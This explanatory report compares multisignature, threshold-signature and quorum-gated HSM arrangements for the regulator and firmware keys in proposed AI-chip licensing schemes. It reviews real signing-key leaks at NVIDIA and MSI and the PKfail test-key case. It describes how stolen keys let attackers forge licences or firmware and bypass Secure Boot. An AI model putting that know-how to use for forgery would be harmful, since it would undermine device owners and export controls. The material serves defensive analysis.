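# Threshold signing for regulator and firmware keys: whether requiring several signers reduces the damage from a leaked private key

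## Signing keys, leaked keys and three ways to require several signers

Threshold signing divides the ability to make a digital signature among several people or organisations, so that a minimum number of them must take part to produce a valid one. It entered AI governance discussions through proposals to build a licence check into the chips that train and run AI models. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a chip that computes only if it holds an unused licence signed by a regulator.

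In such a system, the regulator signs licences with one private key, the licence key, and the chip maker signs firmware with another, the firmware key. Firmware is the low-level software that runs the chip and checks the licence. A chip owner who acquires the licence key can forge licences, and anyone with the firmware key can make altered firmware look legitimate. For the licence key, Petrie briefly suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence, or some fraction of the approved regulators, such as two-thirds. Petrie adds that this choice is not purely technical, because it depends on which organisations regulate AI chips. For the firmware key, Petrie says only that the maker must keep it secure.

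In the smallest version of the two-thirds rule, at least two of the three regulators, A, B and C, must take part in signing. Cryptographers write this as 2 of 3, or t of n in general.

### Keys, signatures and what a chip trusts

A signature scheme has three procedures. Key generation produces a private key and a matching public key. Signing takes the private key and a message and returns a signature. Verification takes the public key, the message and the signature, and returns yes or no. If one character of the message changes after signing, verification fails. The owner can publish the public key because no practical computation today can recover the private key from it.

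Cooper, Feldman and Witte (2018) write in *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* that a signature lets the recipient confirm that nobody has altered the code since it was signed, and identify who controlled it at that time. The signature identifies who controlled the code only while nobody else has the private key, because a thief's signature passes the same check as the owner's.

The device also needs a way to verify the public key, because an attacker can generate a new pair, sign bad firmware and attach the matching public key. Cooper and colleagues solve this with a trust anchor, usually a public-key certificate, which is installed and stored securely on the device in advance. On a chip, the anchor is stored in the hardware. *Mjolnir* (2026), a paper on finding flaws in this kind of firmware, describes the process, known as secure boot. Unchangeable code in read-only memory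 (ROM) checks the first piece of firmware using a public key stored in ROM, fuses or write-once memory. That piece then checks the next, and so on. The fuses are tiny links in the silicon that a manufacturer burns out to record a value permanently. On some AMD processors, they hold a hash (a short fingerprint) of the public key, according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026). The key itself can then arrive with the firmware, and the processor checks that its hash matches the stored one.

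NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell AI chips also start from ROM. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, a dedicated security processor starts as soon as the chip has power, checks the signature on the next piece of firmware and runs it only if the check succeeds. As a result, the chips run only firmware NVIDIA has signed (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*), which makes NVIDIA's firmware key worth stealing.

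How easily a maker can replace a trusted key after a leak depends on where the device keeps it. PCs keep theirs in rewritable memory. The US National Security Agency's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) describes a hierarchy in which one platform key authorises changes to a set of key exchange keys, and those authorise changes to separate lists of allowed and banned software and signers. Replacement is still slow, and in December 2025 the industry was still moving from certificates issued in 2011 to their 2023 successors. The banned list can also fill up. After the BlackLotus malware exploited a flaw in the program that starts Windows, the fingerprints of the vulnerable versions took more memory than many machines had for the list. A public key in ROM cannot be rewritten, so the maker must plan for leaks before the chip ships. The product brief for NVIDIA's H100, which Petrie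 quotes, does list key revocation among the chip's features.

Another problem is that an old firmware version with a known flaw still carries a valid signature. Rollback protection deals with this through a counter in the chip that can only increase, and the chip refuses any firmware with a version number below the counter. IETF's *RFC 9124*, a standard for updating small connected devices, includes an increasing sequence number for the same purpose, and *Automotive HSMs* (2026) calls such counters essential for updates to cars. For AI chips, NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists downgrading from Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier as unsupported for secure-AI users.

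The counter does not stop a thief who has the firmware key, because the thief can put any version number on forged firmware. It is more useful if the licence key leaks. In Petrie's design the firmware contains the regulator's public key, so the maker could issue new firmware with a new public key and raise the counter. An updated chip could then never go back to using the old key. Chips whose owners decline the update would still accept forged licences.

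Signers usually protect a private key with a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores the key and signs with it without releasing it. ND-ISAC (2024), a security group for the US defence industry, reports that a requirement to protect code-signing keys to a federal standard is moving companies towards HSMs. The HSMs in cars instead guard the public keys that the vehicle uses to check updates. A signer's HSM makes the private key hard to copy, but it does not check whether a properly authorised request should be signed.

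### Copied, misused, destroyed, or tricked into use

"The key was compromised" can describe several different events, and requiring more signers does not help equally with all of them.

In the simplest kind of leak, an outsider copies the private key and can then sign anything, anywhere, for as long as devices trust the matching public key. The owner still has the original and may not notice the leak.

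The legitimate holder of a key can misuse it without anyone copying it, by signing something they should not. Petrie gives the example of an employee at a chip maker who inserts a backdoor or produces a modified firmware version. A regulator's official might likewise issue a licence in exchange for a bribe. An HSM does little to prevent this, because the request comes from someone with the right to make it.

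Destroying a key prevents forgery, but it also prevents legitimate signing. Losing the ability to sign because too few signers are available or willing is called lockout. Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, reports a similar failure in decryption. The International Association for Cryptologic Research had divided the key to its election results among three trustees and required all three to take part in decryption. One trustee lost his key, and the association had to void the election. It chose a 2-of-3 rule for the rerun. These keys were used to decrypt votes, not to sign, but losing one key would also cause lockout in a signing scheme that requires every signer.

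A signer can also follow the rules and still sign malicious code. According to the security vendor Evertrust, the attackers of the software company SolarWinds used an implant on its build server. When the company's Orion product was being compiled, the implant replaced one source file with a malicious version, then restored the original afterwards. The server signed the result as usual with the genuine key, so the attackers did not need to steal it. Cooper and colleagues list theft of a signing key and the signing of malicious code as separate threats.

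Under a t of n rule, a forger needs t signers, and the group is locked out once n − t + 1 signers are gone. For 2 of 3, both numbers are two. For the cryptographers' original 3 of 3, they were three and one, so two trustees could not collude successfully, but any one trustee could halt the process by accident. Moving to 2 of 3 let the process survive one lost key but removed the protection against two colluding trustees.

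That count covers copying, misuse and destruction reasonably well if the signers fail independently, but it is a poor guide to deception. If A, B and C all receive the same doctored firmware from the same build server and none of them examines it, all three sign it in good faith and the threshold is met. A single flaw, supplier, insider or deception that defeats several signers at once is called a common-cause compromise. Raising t helps against it only if the extra signers check something the others do not.

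### Three arrangements for a 2 of 3 rule

Regulators A, B and C could put their rule into practice in three ways, which handle the private key very differently. *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization* (Porechna, 2026) provides a useful test for comparing them, called unilateral-signing resistance. An arrangement passes if it meets two conditions. The first is that, from setup onwards, no participant or trusted component ever has, or can reconstruct, enough material to authorise something alone. The second is that an attacker who controls fewer than t signers cannot produce anything the verifier accepts.

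**Multisignature.** Each regulator generates an ordinary key pair, and the chip stores all three public keys. The chip checks each signature attached to a licence and accepts the licence if at least two regulators have validly signed it. Three complete private keys exist, but none is enough on its own, so the arrangement passes Porechna's test. An attacker has to steal two keys, or corrupt or deceive two regulators.

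The counting code now needs protection too. A chip that forgot to check that the signatures came from different keys would accept A's signature twice. Porechna's working example is Safe, a widely used type of programmable cryptocurrency account that accepts a transaction once enough of its owners have approved. Its protection holds only if no add-on or administrative path can get round the count, and a chip would need the same condition. One benefit for regulators is a record of who approved what, since each signature stays separate. (Some authors also use "multisignature" for schemes that merge everyone's signatures into one; those work differently.)

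With a **threshold signature**, the chip stores one public key and checks one ordinary signature, just as it would for a lone regulator. The matching private key exists as three shares, one each for regulators A, B and C, and any two of them can compute a signature together by exchanging messages. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) defines such schemes as working without combining the private key in any single place. It describes the ordinary alternative, in which one party has access to the whole key, as a "system-failure point" for both availability and secrecy. An attacker must again capture two shares or win over two regulators.

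Setup is the weak point in some schemes because a trusted dealer generates the whole key, splits it and hands out the shares. One machine briefly holds the whole key, and a copy made during that time permanently defeats the threshold. Porechna's test covers setup as well as operation, so a scheme with a dealer fails it. To pass, the regulators must generate the shares jointly so that the whole key never exists, and the signing protocol must withstand participants who cheat. How two parties can sign with a key that neither has depends on the signature algorithm. Cryptocurrency custody firms such as Fireblocks and BitGo already offer the technique, while NIST, the US standards institute, was still hearing preview talks on proposed schemes in October 2026.

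A **quorum-gated HSM** holds the complete private key. The regulators send it their approvals, and a rule engine inside or beside the HSM confirms that at least two of the three have agreed before the HSM signs. The chip receives one ordinary signature under one public key, indistinguishable from one that a threshold scheme produced.

This is the easiest of the arrangements to retrofit, and it does stop a single corrupt official from issuing a licence. It still fails Porechna's test, however many approvals it requires, because an attacker who cannot win over two regulators can attack the HSM instead. Porechna points to practical attacks on the commands that other software sends to an HSM, and an attacker who can make the device use its key without permission bypasses the quorum. Moving the rule engine inside the HSM protects it from tampering with outside software, but a single device still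 holds the complete key.

Porechna judges designs, assuming that every component enforces its own rules. The test establishes only whether a successful attack in one place is enough to defeat a design, so a carefully run HSM may well resist attack better than a multisignature whose three regulators keep their keys on similar laptops.

If a single regulator's key leaks, the thief can license any chip that trusts the matching public key. Under a 2 of 3 multisignature, a thief with A's key can put A's valid signature on any licence, but the chip will reject it without a second signer's signature. Until somebody removes A's public key from the chips, though, the thief needs to steal only one more key. A thief who steals one key share in a threshold scheme is in much the same position, but the repair can be easier. Some schemes let the holders refresh their shares while keeping the same public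 key, so the stolen share no longer combines with the new ones and no chip needs an update. With a quorum-gated HSM, the damage depends on which key leaks. A thief with A's approval key can give only one of the two required approvals. A thief with a copy of the key inside the HSM can do as much as one with a lone regulator's key, without approval from A, B or C.

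## Two proposed licensing schemes for AI chips and the keys they depend on

The two-thirds suggestion takes up one sentence of Petrie's 2024 paper, which is mostly about how to put a licence check on AI chips within a year, using security hardware that many of them already have. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers American export controls, had earlier asked for technical ways to support its October 2022 restrictions on AI chips. In January 2024, two groups of researchers, with Onni Aarne and Gabriel Kulp as first authors, described such a check, known as Offline Licensing, in which chips stop working unless their owners keep supplying up-to-date licences. A smuggled chip would soon stop working, and a regulator alarmed by a new AI capability could stop chips more widely by issuing no more licences. Petrie proposed a minimal version that a chip maker could deliver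 as a firmware update, even to chips it had already sold.

### The 2024 design: a licence check in firmware

A licence in this design is a small file containing one chip's identity number, a serial number for the licence and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The regulator signs the file with the licence key. Petrie's example grants 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under a week. The design uses clock cycles because every AI chip can count them. Finer measures of computing work exist, but the aim here is only to switch chips on or off.

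After secure boot, the firmware looks for a licence in memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. It then checks four things:

1. The identity number in the licence matches the chip's own.
2. The serial number is higher than that of any licence the chip has already used.
3. The allowance is reasonable (a negative number, for example, is not).
4. The signature is valid under the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.

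If the licence passes, the chip records the licence's serial number, adds the allowance to a meter and runs normally while the meter counts down. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and computes nothing. Switching off the power forfeits the rest of the current licence.

The second check works only if the owner cannot rewrite the record of used licences, since otherwise they could reuse one licence forever. Petrie proposes keeping the record in the chip's fuses, alongside the rollback counter, but guesses that only tens or hundreds of fuse bits are free. If each licence burns one bit, a hundred bits would last less than two years at one licence a week. Giving each licence a larger allowance would make the bits last longer, but chips would then run for longer after a regulator stopped issuing licences.

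Owners could also save up licences, because a licence specifies a chip but no date. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue new ones. The proof would be a device attestation, a report on the chip's state that the chip signs with its own private key.

The paper leaves open who should decide on licences, but says it should probably not be the chip makers, who might fear bad publicity from turning customers away. The makers' servers could still deliver the licences once a regulator had signed them. Petrie notes that this would prevent makers from approving licences by accident. It would not stop a maker, or someone with the maker's firmware key, from deliberately bypassing the regulators.

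### The firmware key outranks the licence keys

Under a two-thirds rule, the regulators' public keys and the code that counts their signatures would be in the firmware, and only the maker's signature would protect them from alteration. The chip's hardware accepts firmware signed by the maker, and the chip would accept the regulators' signatures only because that firmware lists their keys.

A thief with the firmware key therefore does not need to forge a licence. The thief can sign firmware that lists the thief's own public key, sets the required number of signatures to zero, or omits the licence check. Raising the requirement from 2 of 3 regulators to 20 of 30 makes it harder to steal enough licence keys, but an attacker who takes the other route still needs only one firmware key.

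An attacker might get the same result without stealing a key, by loading a signed firmware release that has a flaw in its licence check. Petrie proposes thorough testing and a fix that raises the rollback counter. Both depend on people outside the group of regulators.

Requiring several regulators to sign can still be useful. Chip makers already have strong commercial reasons to protect their firmware keys, so a new licensing office may well be the easier target, and a quorum of regulators would remove that weak point. But anyone able to steal or misuse the firmware key could still defeat the system. Guarding against that would mean requiring several parties to approve firmware too, as a later proposal called FlexHEG does with governments.

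### Replacing a leaked licence key

If a single regulator signs all licences and its key leaks, the maker has to replace the regulator's public key through a firmware update that also raises the rollback counter. Chips that leave the factory afterwards trust only the new key.

Honest owners have to update their firmware, because the regulator now signs only with its new key and the old firmware rejects those licences. An owner with the leaked key does not need the regulator, and can keep the old firmware and forge licences for any number of chips. The design checks only that a licence's allowance is reasonable, so unless the firmware sets a tight upper limit, one forged licence could keep a chip running until someone switches it off.

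Petrie discusses how to get the original licensing firmware onto chips already in use, and the same methods would apply to a replacement key. A government could require the update by law or make it a condition of favourable treatment for future chip purchases, and the maker could make it a condition of the warranty. Attestations would show who had complied. Most commercial owners would probably comply, but smuggled chips have no warranty and their owners don't report to anyone. If a million chips trusted the leaked key and 99% of them received the update, 10,000 would still accept forgeries. In a later paper, Petrie aims to prevent unauthorised use on that scale, 10,000 chips or more.

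The maker could write firmware that stops after a set amount of use unless the owner installs a newer version. The 2024 design does not include this. Such firmware would need a usage count that the owner could not reset, and it would give the maker its own off-switch.

Under a 2 of 3 rule, the first leak is much less urgent because the regulators have time to replace the key before a second one leaks. But a chip that never updates keeps accepting the leaked key after it has been replaced. If A's key leaks in the first year and B's in the fourth, that chip accepts forged licences, even though A replaced its key three years earlier.

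### The 2025 design: keys wired into the silicon

Petrie concedes that the firmware design is also open to physical attack unless the hardware is changed. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes building the check into the circuits of future chips. Each chip would contain thousands of small "security blocks", each controlling a simple but essential operation, such as sending a packet of data left or right. Each block has an allowance that starts at zero when the power comes on and falls by one with every operation. At zero, the block stops the operation it controls.

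An attacker with laboratory equipment might manage to disable one block, but to use the chip they would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the working logic beside them. At about 40,000 transistors per block, 10,000 blocks would take up only roughly 0.5% of the transistors in an NVIDIA H100.

In this design, each licence answers a single request. A block generates a random 128-bit number called a nonce, and the chip's owner sends it to whoever authorises use. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce. The block checks the signature against a public key and, if it is valid, increases its allowance. Keeping old licences is pointless because, even after 36 trillion of them, the chance that a new nonce matches an earlier one is about 1 in 10²⁵.

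The manufacturer builds the public key permanently into the circuit, in mask ROM. Petrie prefers this to writing the key into fuses afterwards, when someone could enter the wrong key by accident or on purpose. Software on the chip only carries requests out and licences back, and everything outside a block is treated as untrusted. Someone with the firmware key could stop the chip by interrupting that traffic, but could not forge a licence.

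The risk of tampering moves to the design office and the factory, where a malicious insider could wire in a different public key. To guard against this, Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart and photographing a sample of finished chips.

Having thousands of blocks doesn't protect against key theft, because every block with the same public key accepts the same forgeries. Petrie's paper recommends a quorum of independent parties, HSMs with strong physical access controls, and different keys for different batches of chips.

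HSMs are more useful here than in the 2024 design, where a corrupt official with one afternoon at the signing machine could sign years of licences for a list of chips, and the recipients could store them. In the 2025 design, the official can answer only requests that running blocks have already made. If the HSM prevents copying and each licence grants a modest allowance, the recipients stop benefiting soon after the official loses access.

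Using a separate key for each batch limits the damage from a leaked key. If a million chips came in ten batches of 100,000, one stolen key would unlock a tenth of them. But with three regulators there would be 30 private keys to protect, and a regulator that kept all ten of its keys in one HSM could lose them all at once. The batches would also have to be large, because changing a key in mask ROM means changing one of the masks used to print the chip. A maker would probably assign keys by production run.

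Existing chips keep their keys for life, even if the owner would accept an update. After a leak, the regulators can only make sure that the next production run has a new key. Lost keys can't be replaced on existing chips either. Petrie warns that chips would be permanently disabled if an attacker destroyed all the keys. In the 2024 design, the maker could restore them with new firmware. The 2025 paper recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, though each backup is another target for theft. Under a 2 of 3 rule, if two regulators lost their keys and had no backups, a million chips would become permanently unusable.

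Because the wired-in keys cannot be changed, threshold schemes that let holders refresh their shares have a clear advantage over a multisignature. Refreshing makes a stolen share useless, unless the thief has already obtained a second one. With a multisignature, the chips would accept signatures from a leaked key for as long as they worked.

### Two billion licences a day

To calculate how likely a nonce is to repeat, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licences per block per day. The numbers come from a footnote and are not an operating plan, but they show how much signing the design could require:

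1,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 = 2 billion licences a day

2,000,000,000 ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 23,000 licences a second

Under a 2-of-3 multisignature, each licence needs two signatures, which comes to about 46,000 signatures a second. The 2024 design needs far fewer signatures. A million chips with one licence a week each would require fewer than two licences a second.

Computers can sign requests at these rates, but people cannot review them. An official might instead allow a company to run 20,000 chips until March, and software would then sign every request that fits that decision. If regulator B's software relies on regulator A's list of approved customers, a false entry gets past both regulators, so B needs its own list, based on its own enquiries.

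A co-signer has little to check in each request. In the main version of the 2025 design, the nonce is a random number that doesn't identify the chip that produced it. Signers could refuse requests beyond the number a customer's approved chips should need, but an owner with 20,000 approved chips could switch off 1,000 and submit requests from 1,000 smuggled chips instead. Petrie also describes a nonce made from a block's permanent identity number and a counter, which would let signers identify the block that sent the request. That version needs extra fuse memory in every block, about 2,000 bits for daily licences over five years.

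One way to reduce the signing load, which Petrie does not discuss, is to cover many requests with one signature. A computer hashes the requests in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree. The regulators sign only the final hash. Each block receives that signature along with the few intermediate hashes it needs to confirm that its own nonce was included. With Petrie's assumed volume, the numbers would be:

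| One signature covers | Joint signatures needed | Intermediate hashes sent to each block |
|---|---|---|
| One request | 23,000 a second | None |
| All current requests from one chip | 23 a second | 10 |
| All current requests from a site with 20,000 chips | 100 a day | 25 |

With a hundred requests a day, officials at several regulators could review each one. They would judge the customer and the number of requests, since they couldn't interpret the hash. One mistaken approval would let 20,000 chips run for half a day. Every block would also need circuitry to check the hashes.

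Alternatively, the regulators could keep a root key that they can use only together. Once a month they would use it to sign a statement authorising a temporary working key, which would sign individual licences by itself. The blocks would have only the root's public key wired in, so the regulators could change the working key without changing the chips. A thief who copied a working key could forge licences, but in theory only until the end of the month.

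However, a block needs a way to detect when the month is over. The blocks in Petrie's main version have no calendar and retain nothing after a power cut, so they would still accept a working key from two years ago. Storing the latest month in fuses would not be enough, because an owner with a stolen working key would never load the next month's statement. Each block would have to limit how many licences it accepts under one working key, for example to 60, until it received a newer key. That count must survive a power cut, and at one fuse bit per licence, two licences a day for five years would use 3,650 bits in every block.

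### NVIDIA's objection to kill switches

In August 2025 NVIDIA rejected all such mechanisms in a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr. A Chinese regulator had recently summoned the company over alleged security risks in its chips, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* points out that the company's processors run in CT scanners and air-traffic radar systems, and argues that a built-in way to disable them would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. NVIDIA says sound security depends on layers of protection, so that no single weakness can shut a system down.

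Requiring several signers solves part of this problem. A thief who steals one licence key can no longer forge licences, and under a 2 of 3 rule one regulator cannot cut off a customer if the other two disagree.

NVIDIA's main worry, however, is that somebody will turn chips off, and a high threshold makes that easier. In both designs a chip halts when its licences stop arriving, so an attacker can stop chips by disabling enough signers. With nine regulators and a two-thirds rule, an attacker must compromise six to forge a licence but disable only four to block all licences. If the rule is 8 of 9, disabling two is enough. With a simple majority, 5 of 9, either attack requires five. Licences that last several days, which Petrie recommends in case of network failures, would give the regulators some time to recover.

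The blog post also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a built-in means of government access. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it. Clipper suggests that a quorum alone may not be enough. The government had split each chip's access key between two federal agencies, but the split did not prevent flaws elsewhere in the system or win over the public.

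Some of NVIDIA's criticism is aimed at secret backdoors and applies less to a published mechanism that buyers know about. NVIDIA's own firmware key is also a powerful single point of control, although owners can usually decide whether to install an update. Requiring a quorum of regulators does not address the complaint that a hardwired switch is "beyond user control". A licensing scheme is meant to take control away from owners, and they are not among the regulators who sign.

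Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the main objection to remote disabling is political, because many states will refuse to accept the leverage it gives whoever can switch off other countries' chips. Ansari reports that researchers have suggested requiring several independent jurisdictions to agree, but that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

### What existed by the end of 2026

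Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept for the firmware design would take about three months and a more robust version six. More than two years later, there is no public sign that a chip maker has built either design. In April 2026, Ansari assessed 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware and classed off-switches like Petrie's as "requires R&D", meaning they are plausible but have no working prototype.

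Ansari gave the lowest rating, "speculative", to a related idea in which several parties must cryptographically approve a large AI training run before it starts. Nobody had built a prototype of that either. Its unsolved problems include how to manage the keys, what to do when a signer fails to respond, who chooses the signers and how much delay the approvals add. A quorum for chip licences would face the same problems.

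Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks features of Intel processors, is a partial precedent, but the seller issues the licence and no regulator takes part. The Future of Life Institute describes another, a proof of concept in which the owner of an AI model leases it to someone else and keeps an enforceable off-switch. It runs on ordinary Intel processors but may not be ready for deployment, and it controls the use of a model rather than a chip.

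In the United States, the closest thing to a legal requirement is the Chip Security Act, a bill against chip smuggling that advanced in March 2026, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" within a year of enactment, for verifying whether somebody has illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, such as periodic audits at the customer's site.

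The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) likewise mentions audits, legal attestations and location trackers, but not a licence that a chip would need to run. The office expects the bill to give BIS enough extra work for ten full-time employees. Ten people would be a small staff for the volume of requests in Petrie's 2025 design, even if software did nearly all the signing.

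Even the bill's tracking requirements have been disputed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called them "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, says NVIDIA representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

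The measures gained ground in December, when Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills for inclusion in the annual defence act, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the act. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the text includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote on it that same week. If chip makers meet those requirements with a location check in firmware, the check will depend on the same firmware key as Petrie's 2024 design.

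## Firmware and code-signing keys that leaked: NVIDIA, MSI and PKfail

Two of NVIDIA's signing keys leaked in 2022, and 32 keys from the PC maker MSI leaked the following year. In 2024, researchers found that hundreds of PC and server models trusted test keys that the manufacturers should have replaced before selling the machines.

### NVIDIA, 2022: expired certificates that Windows still accepted

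On 23 February 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ attacked NVIDIA, according to Vumetric's *Nvidia's Stolen Code-Signing Certs Used to Sign Malware* (2022). The group claimed to have 1 TB of the company's data and demanded that NVIDIA release its drivers as open source. It published about 20 GB, including two code-signing certificates with their private keys, according to HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*. NVIDIA had used these keys to sign Windows drivers and programs, which is separate from signing the firmware that its chips check at start-up.

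The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still runs drivers signed with certain certificates issued before 29 July 2015, including the older NVIDIA one, according to Vumetric's *Leaked stolen Nvidia key can sign Windows malware* (2022). Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* reports that signed malware turned up within hours of a researcher's warning about the certificates. At least two programs that carried NVIDIA's signature but were not written by NVIDIA appeared in VirusTotal, a database of malware samples.

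The stolen keys worked wherever Windows applied its older rules, so there is no list of affected models. Since 2016, Windows 10 with Secure Boot on has required new drivers to have a stricter type of certificate than the stolen ones. Revocation was unreliable because the Windows check on drivers does not enforce it, according to *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse*. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* relays advice that administrators write their own rules to block the certificates, and quotes a consultant who expected Microsoft to add them to its revocation list soon.

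### MSI, 2023: public keys fixed in fuses

In spring 2023 a ransomware group called Money Message broke into MSI, which makes laptops and motherboards, and demanded $4 million. MSI did not pay, and the group began publishing the stolen files, according to Help Net Security's *MSI's firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked*. Matrosov and Pagani (2025), in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, list the private keys in the 1.5 TB archive:

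- four keys for Intel Boot Guard, affecting 116 MSI devices
- 27 keys for signing firmware images, affecting 57 MSI products
- one Intel OEM key, affecting 14 devices from several manufacturers

Both researchers work for Binarly, a firmware security company. Binarly's earlier post, *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023), reports that the leaked Boot Guard keys affected 166 products.

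Boot Guard, a form of secure boot, starts from a hash of the manufacturer's root public key stored in the chipset's fuses. The matching private key signs a file that contains the hash of a second public key. The second key's private half signs another file, which contains the hash of the first block of firmware.

Either private key is enough to defeat the check, and the MSI leak included both. Someone with the second key can approve altered firmware directly, while someone with the root key can approve a second key of their own. The Intel OEM key could also unlock a debugging mode with extensive access to the machine.

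According to *A massive data breach has left Intel scrambling for solutions*, Intel responded that system manufacturers generate the Boot Guard keys and that these are not Intel's own signing keys. Binarly had found that a key from an earlier leak was used on both Intel and Supermicro devices, so it suspected that Intel sometimes generated keys for its customers.

Binarly searched the firmware on MSI's website for suspicious changes and concluded that nobody had planted malicious code there during the breach. That doesn't rule out that someone has used the leaked keys to sign forged firmware and install it elsewhere. After the leak, a valid signature no longer proved that an image came from MSI. MSI urged customers to take firmware only from its official website.

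Replacing the root key is difficult because its hash is stored in the fuses. Binarly says revoking such keys can take years or be impossible by design. Unless a device has another way to change its root key, MSI has to keep signing legitimate updates with the leaked one. Matrosov and Pagani still found leaked Boot Guard keys in firmware released in 2025, and they attribute this to the fuses.

MSI's was one of at least three leaks of Boot Guard keys in as many years:

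| Leak | How the keys got out | Boot Guard keys | What Binarly found affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LC/FC, a manufacturer for Lenovo, 2022 | Somebody posted source code on GitHub | 5, plus one key for sensor firmware | 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel |
| MSI, 2023 | Ransomware group published stolen files | 4 | 116 MSI devices |
| Clevo, a laptop maker, 2025 | Clevo's firmware update package contained them | 2 | 15 firmware images for Gigabyte devices |

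Anyone who downloaded the Clevo update could extract the keys, so the leak required no break-in. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-11577* (2025), an entry in a public register of vulnerabilities, says the keys were included inadvertently.

### PKfail, 2024: test keys in finished products

PKfail concerned the platform key, which controls a PC's other Secure Boot keys and lists. American Megatrends International (AMI), which supplies firmware to many PC makers, included a test platform key in its sample code. The certificate's name contained the words "DO NOT TRUST", and AMI expected its customers to replace the key with their own, but many shipped the test key.

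Binarly's *PKfail* (2024) identified almost 900 affected device models and 22 different untrusted keys. More than 10% of the firmware images in Binarly's collection contained an untrusted key. Among images from the previous four years, the share was 8%. The earliest affected image dated from May 2012 and the latest from June 2024, a month before Binarly published its findings.

AMI had shared these keys with its commercial partners, so they were never closely held. Then somebody, probably an employee of a contract manufacturer, publicly posted source code on GitHub that included one of the private keys in an encrypted file with a four-character password. Binarly (2025) dates this to January 2023, a year and a half before the disclosure. More than 200 models trusted that key, according to TechSpot, and those were in much more immediate danger than the rest of the 900.

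An attacker needs privileged access to the machine as well as the private key. With both, they can run their own code before the operating system loads, even with Secure Boot on. Binarly demonstrated this on fully updated Windows and Ubuntu machines, but its reports describe no real attack that used the leaked key.

Binarly also set up a free service for checking firmware. Pagani (2024), in *PKfail Two Months Later*, reports that users had uploaded 10,095 images, of which 791 (7.8%) had an untrusted key. Pagani gives the share as 8.5%, apparently from dividing by the number of safe images instead of the total. People who had reason to worry were probably more likely to upload, so neither figure is a good estimate for all PCs. The key from GitHub was the most common, appearing in 230 images. The service found untrusted keys in medical devices, cash machines and voting machines. It also found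 61 images containing a test key that another supplier, Insyde, had generated in 2011.

According to Techzine, the use of AMI's test keys had been publicly listed as a vulnerability since 2016. The label on the keys had no effect because no software checked for it. CERT/CC's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* says no automatic safeguard kept such keys out of finished products.

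The owner or the manufacturer can replace a platform key, unlike MSI's Boot Guard keys, because it is stored in rewritable memory. CERT/CC, which coordinates responses to software flaws, recommends a firmware update and hosts a tool from Microsoft and its partners that installs a new key. Publicity seems to have helped, since Matrosov and Pagani found that the share of affected devices was rising until the disclosure and then dropped sharply. By May 2025, they had seen no affected device released that year.

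Test keys have continued to turn up in other products. Some Supermicro servers use one for the controller that lets administrators manage the machine remotely, and the public half may be in write-once memory. Supermicro says that the private key has not leaked and that it protects it like a production key. *Joe's Software Emporium came with your Lenovo* (Iain, December 2026) covers the latest firmware for 50 popular Lenovo laptop families from 2016 to 2019. In 23 of those families, the factory list of trusted certificates included one with the default name from an old Microsoft testing tool. Owners who reset their keys to remove this certificate restored it instead, because it was part of the factory settings.

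### Replacing keys on devices already sold

Nobody has published a count of the machines that still trust a leaked key. The figures above are for models or firmware images, and one model can represent many machines. *Broken Trust* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2026) tracks around 10,000 recent device models and classes a quarter of them as end-of-life because they have had no firmware release for two years. Owners of those models are unlikely to get a new platform key unless they install it themselves.

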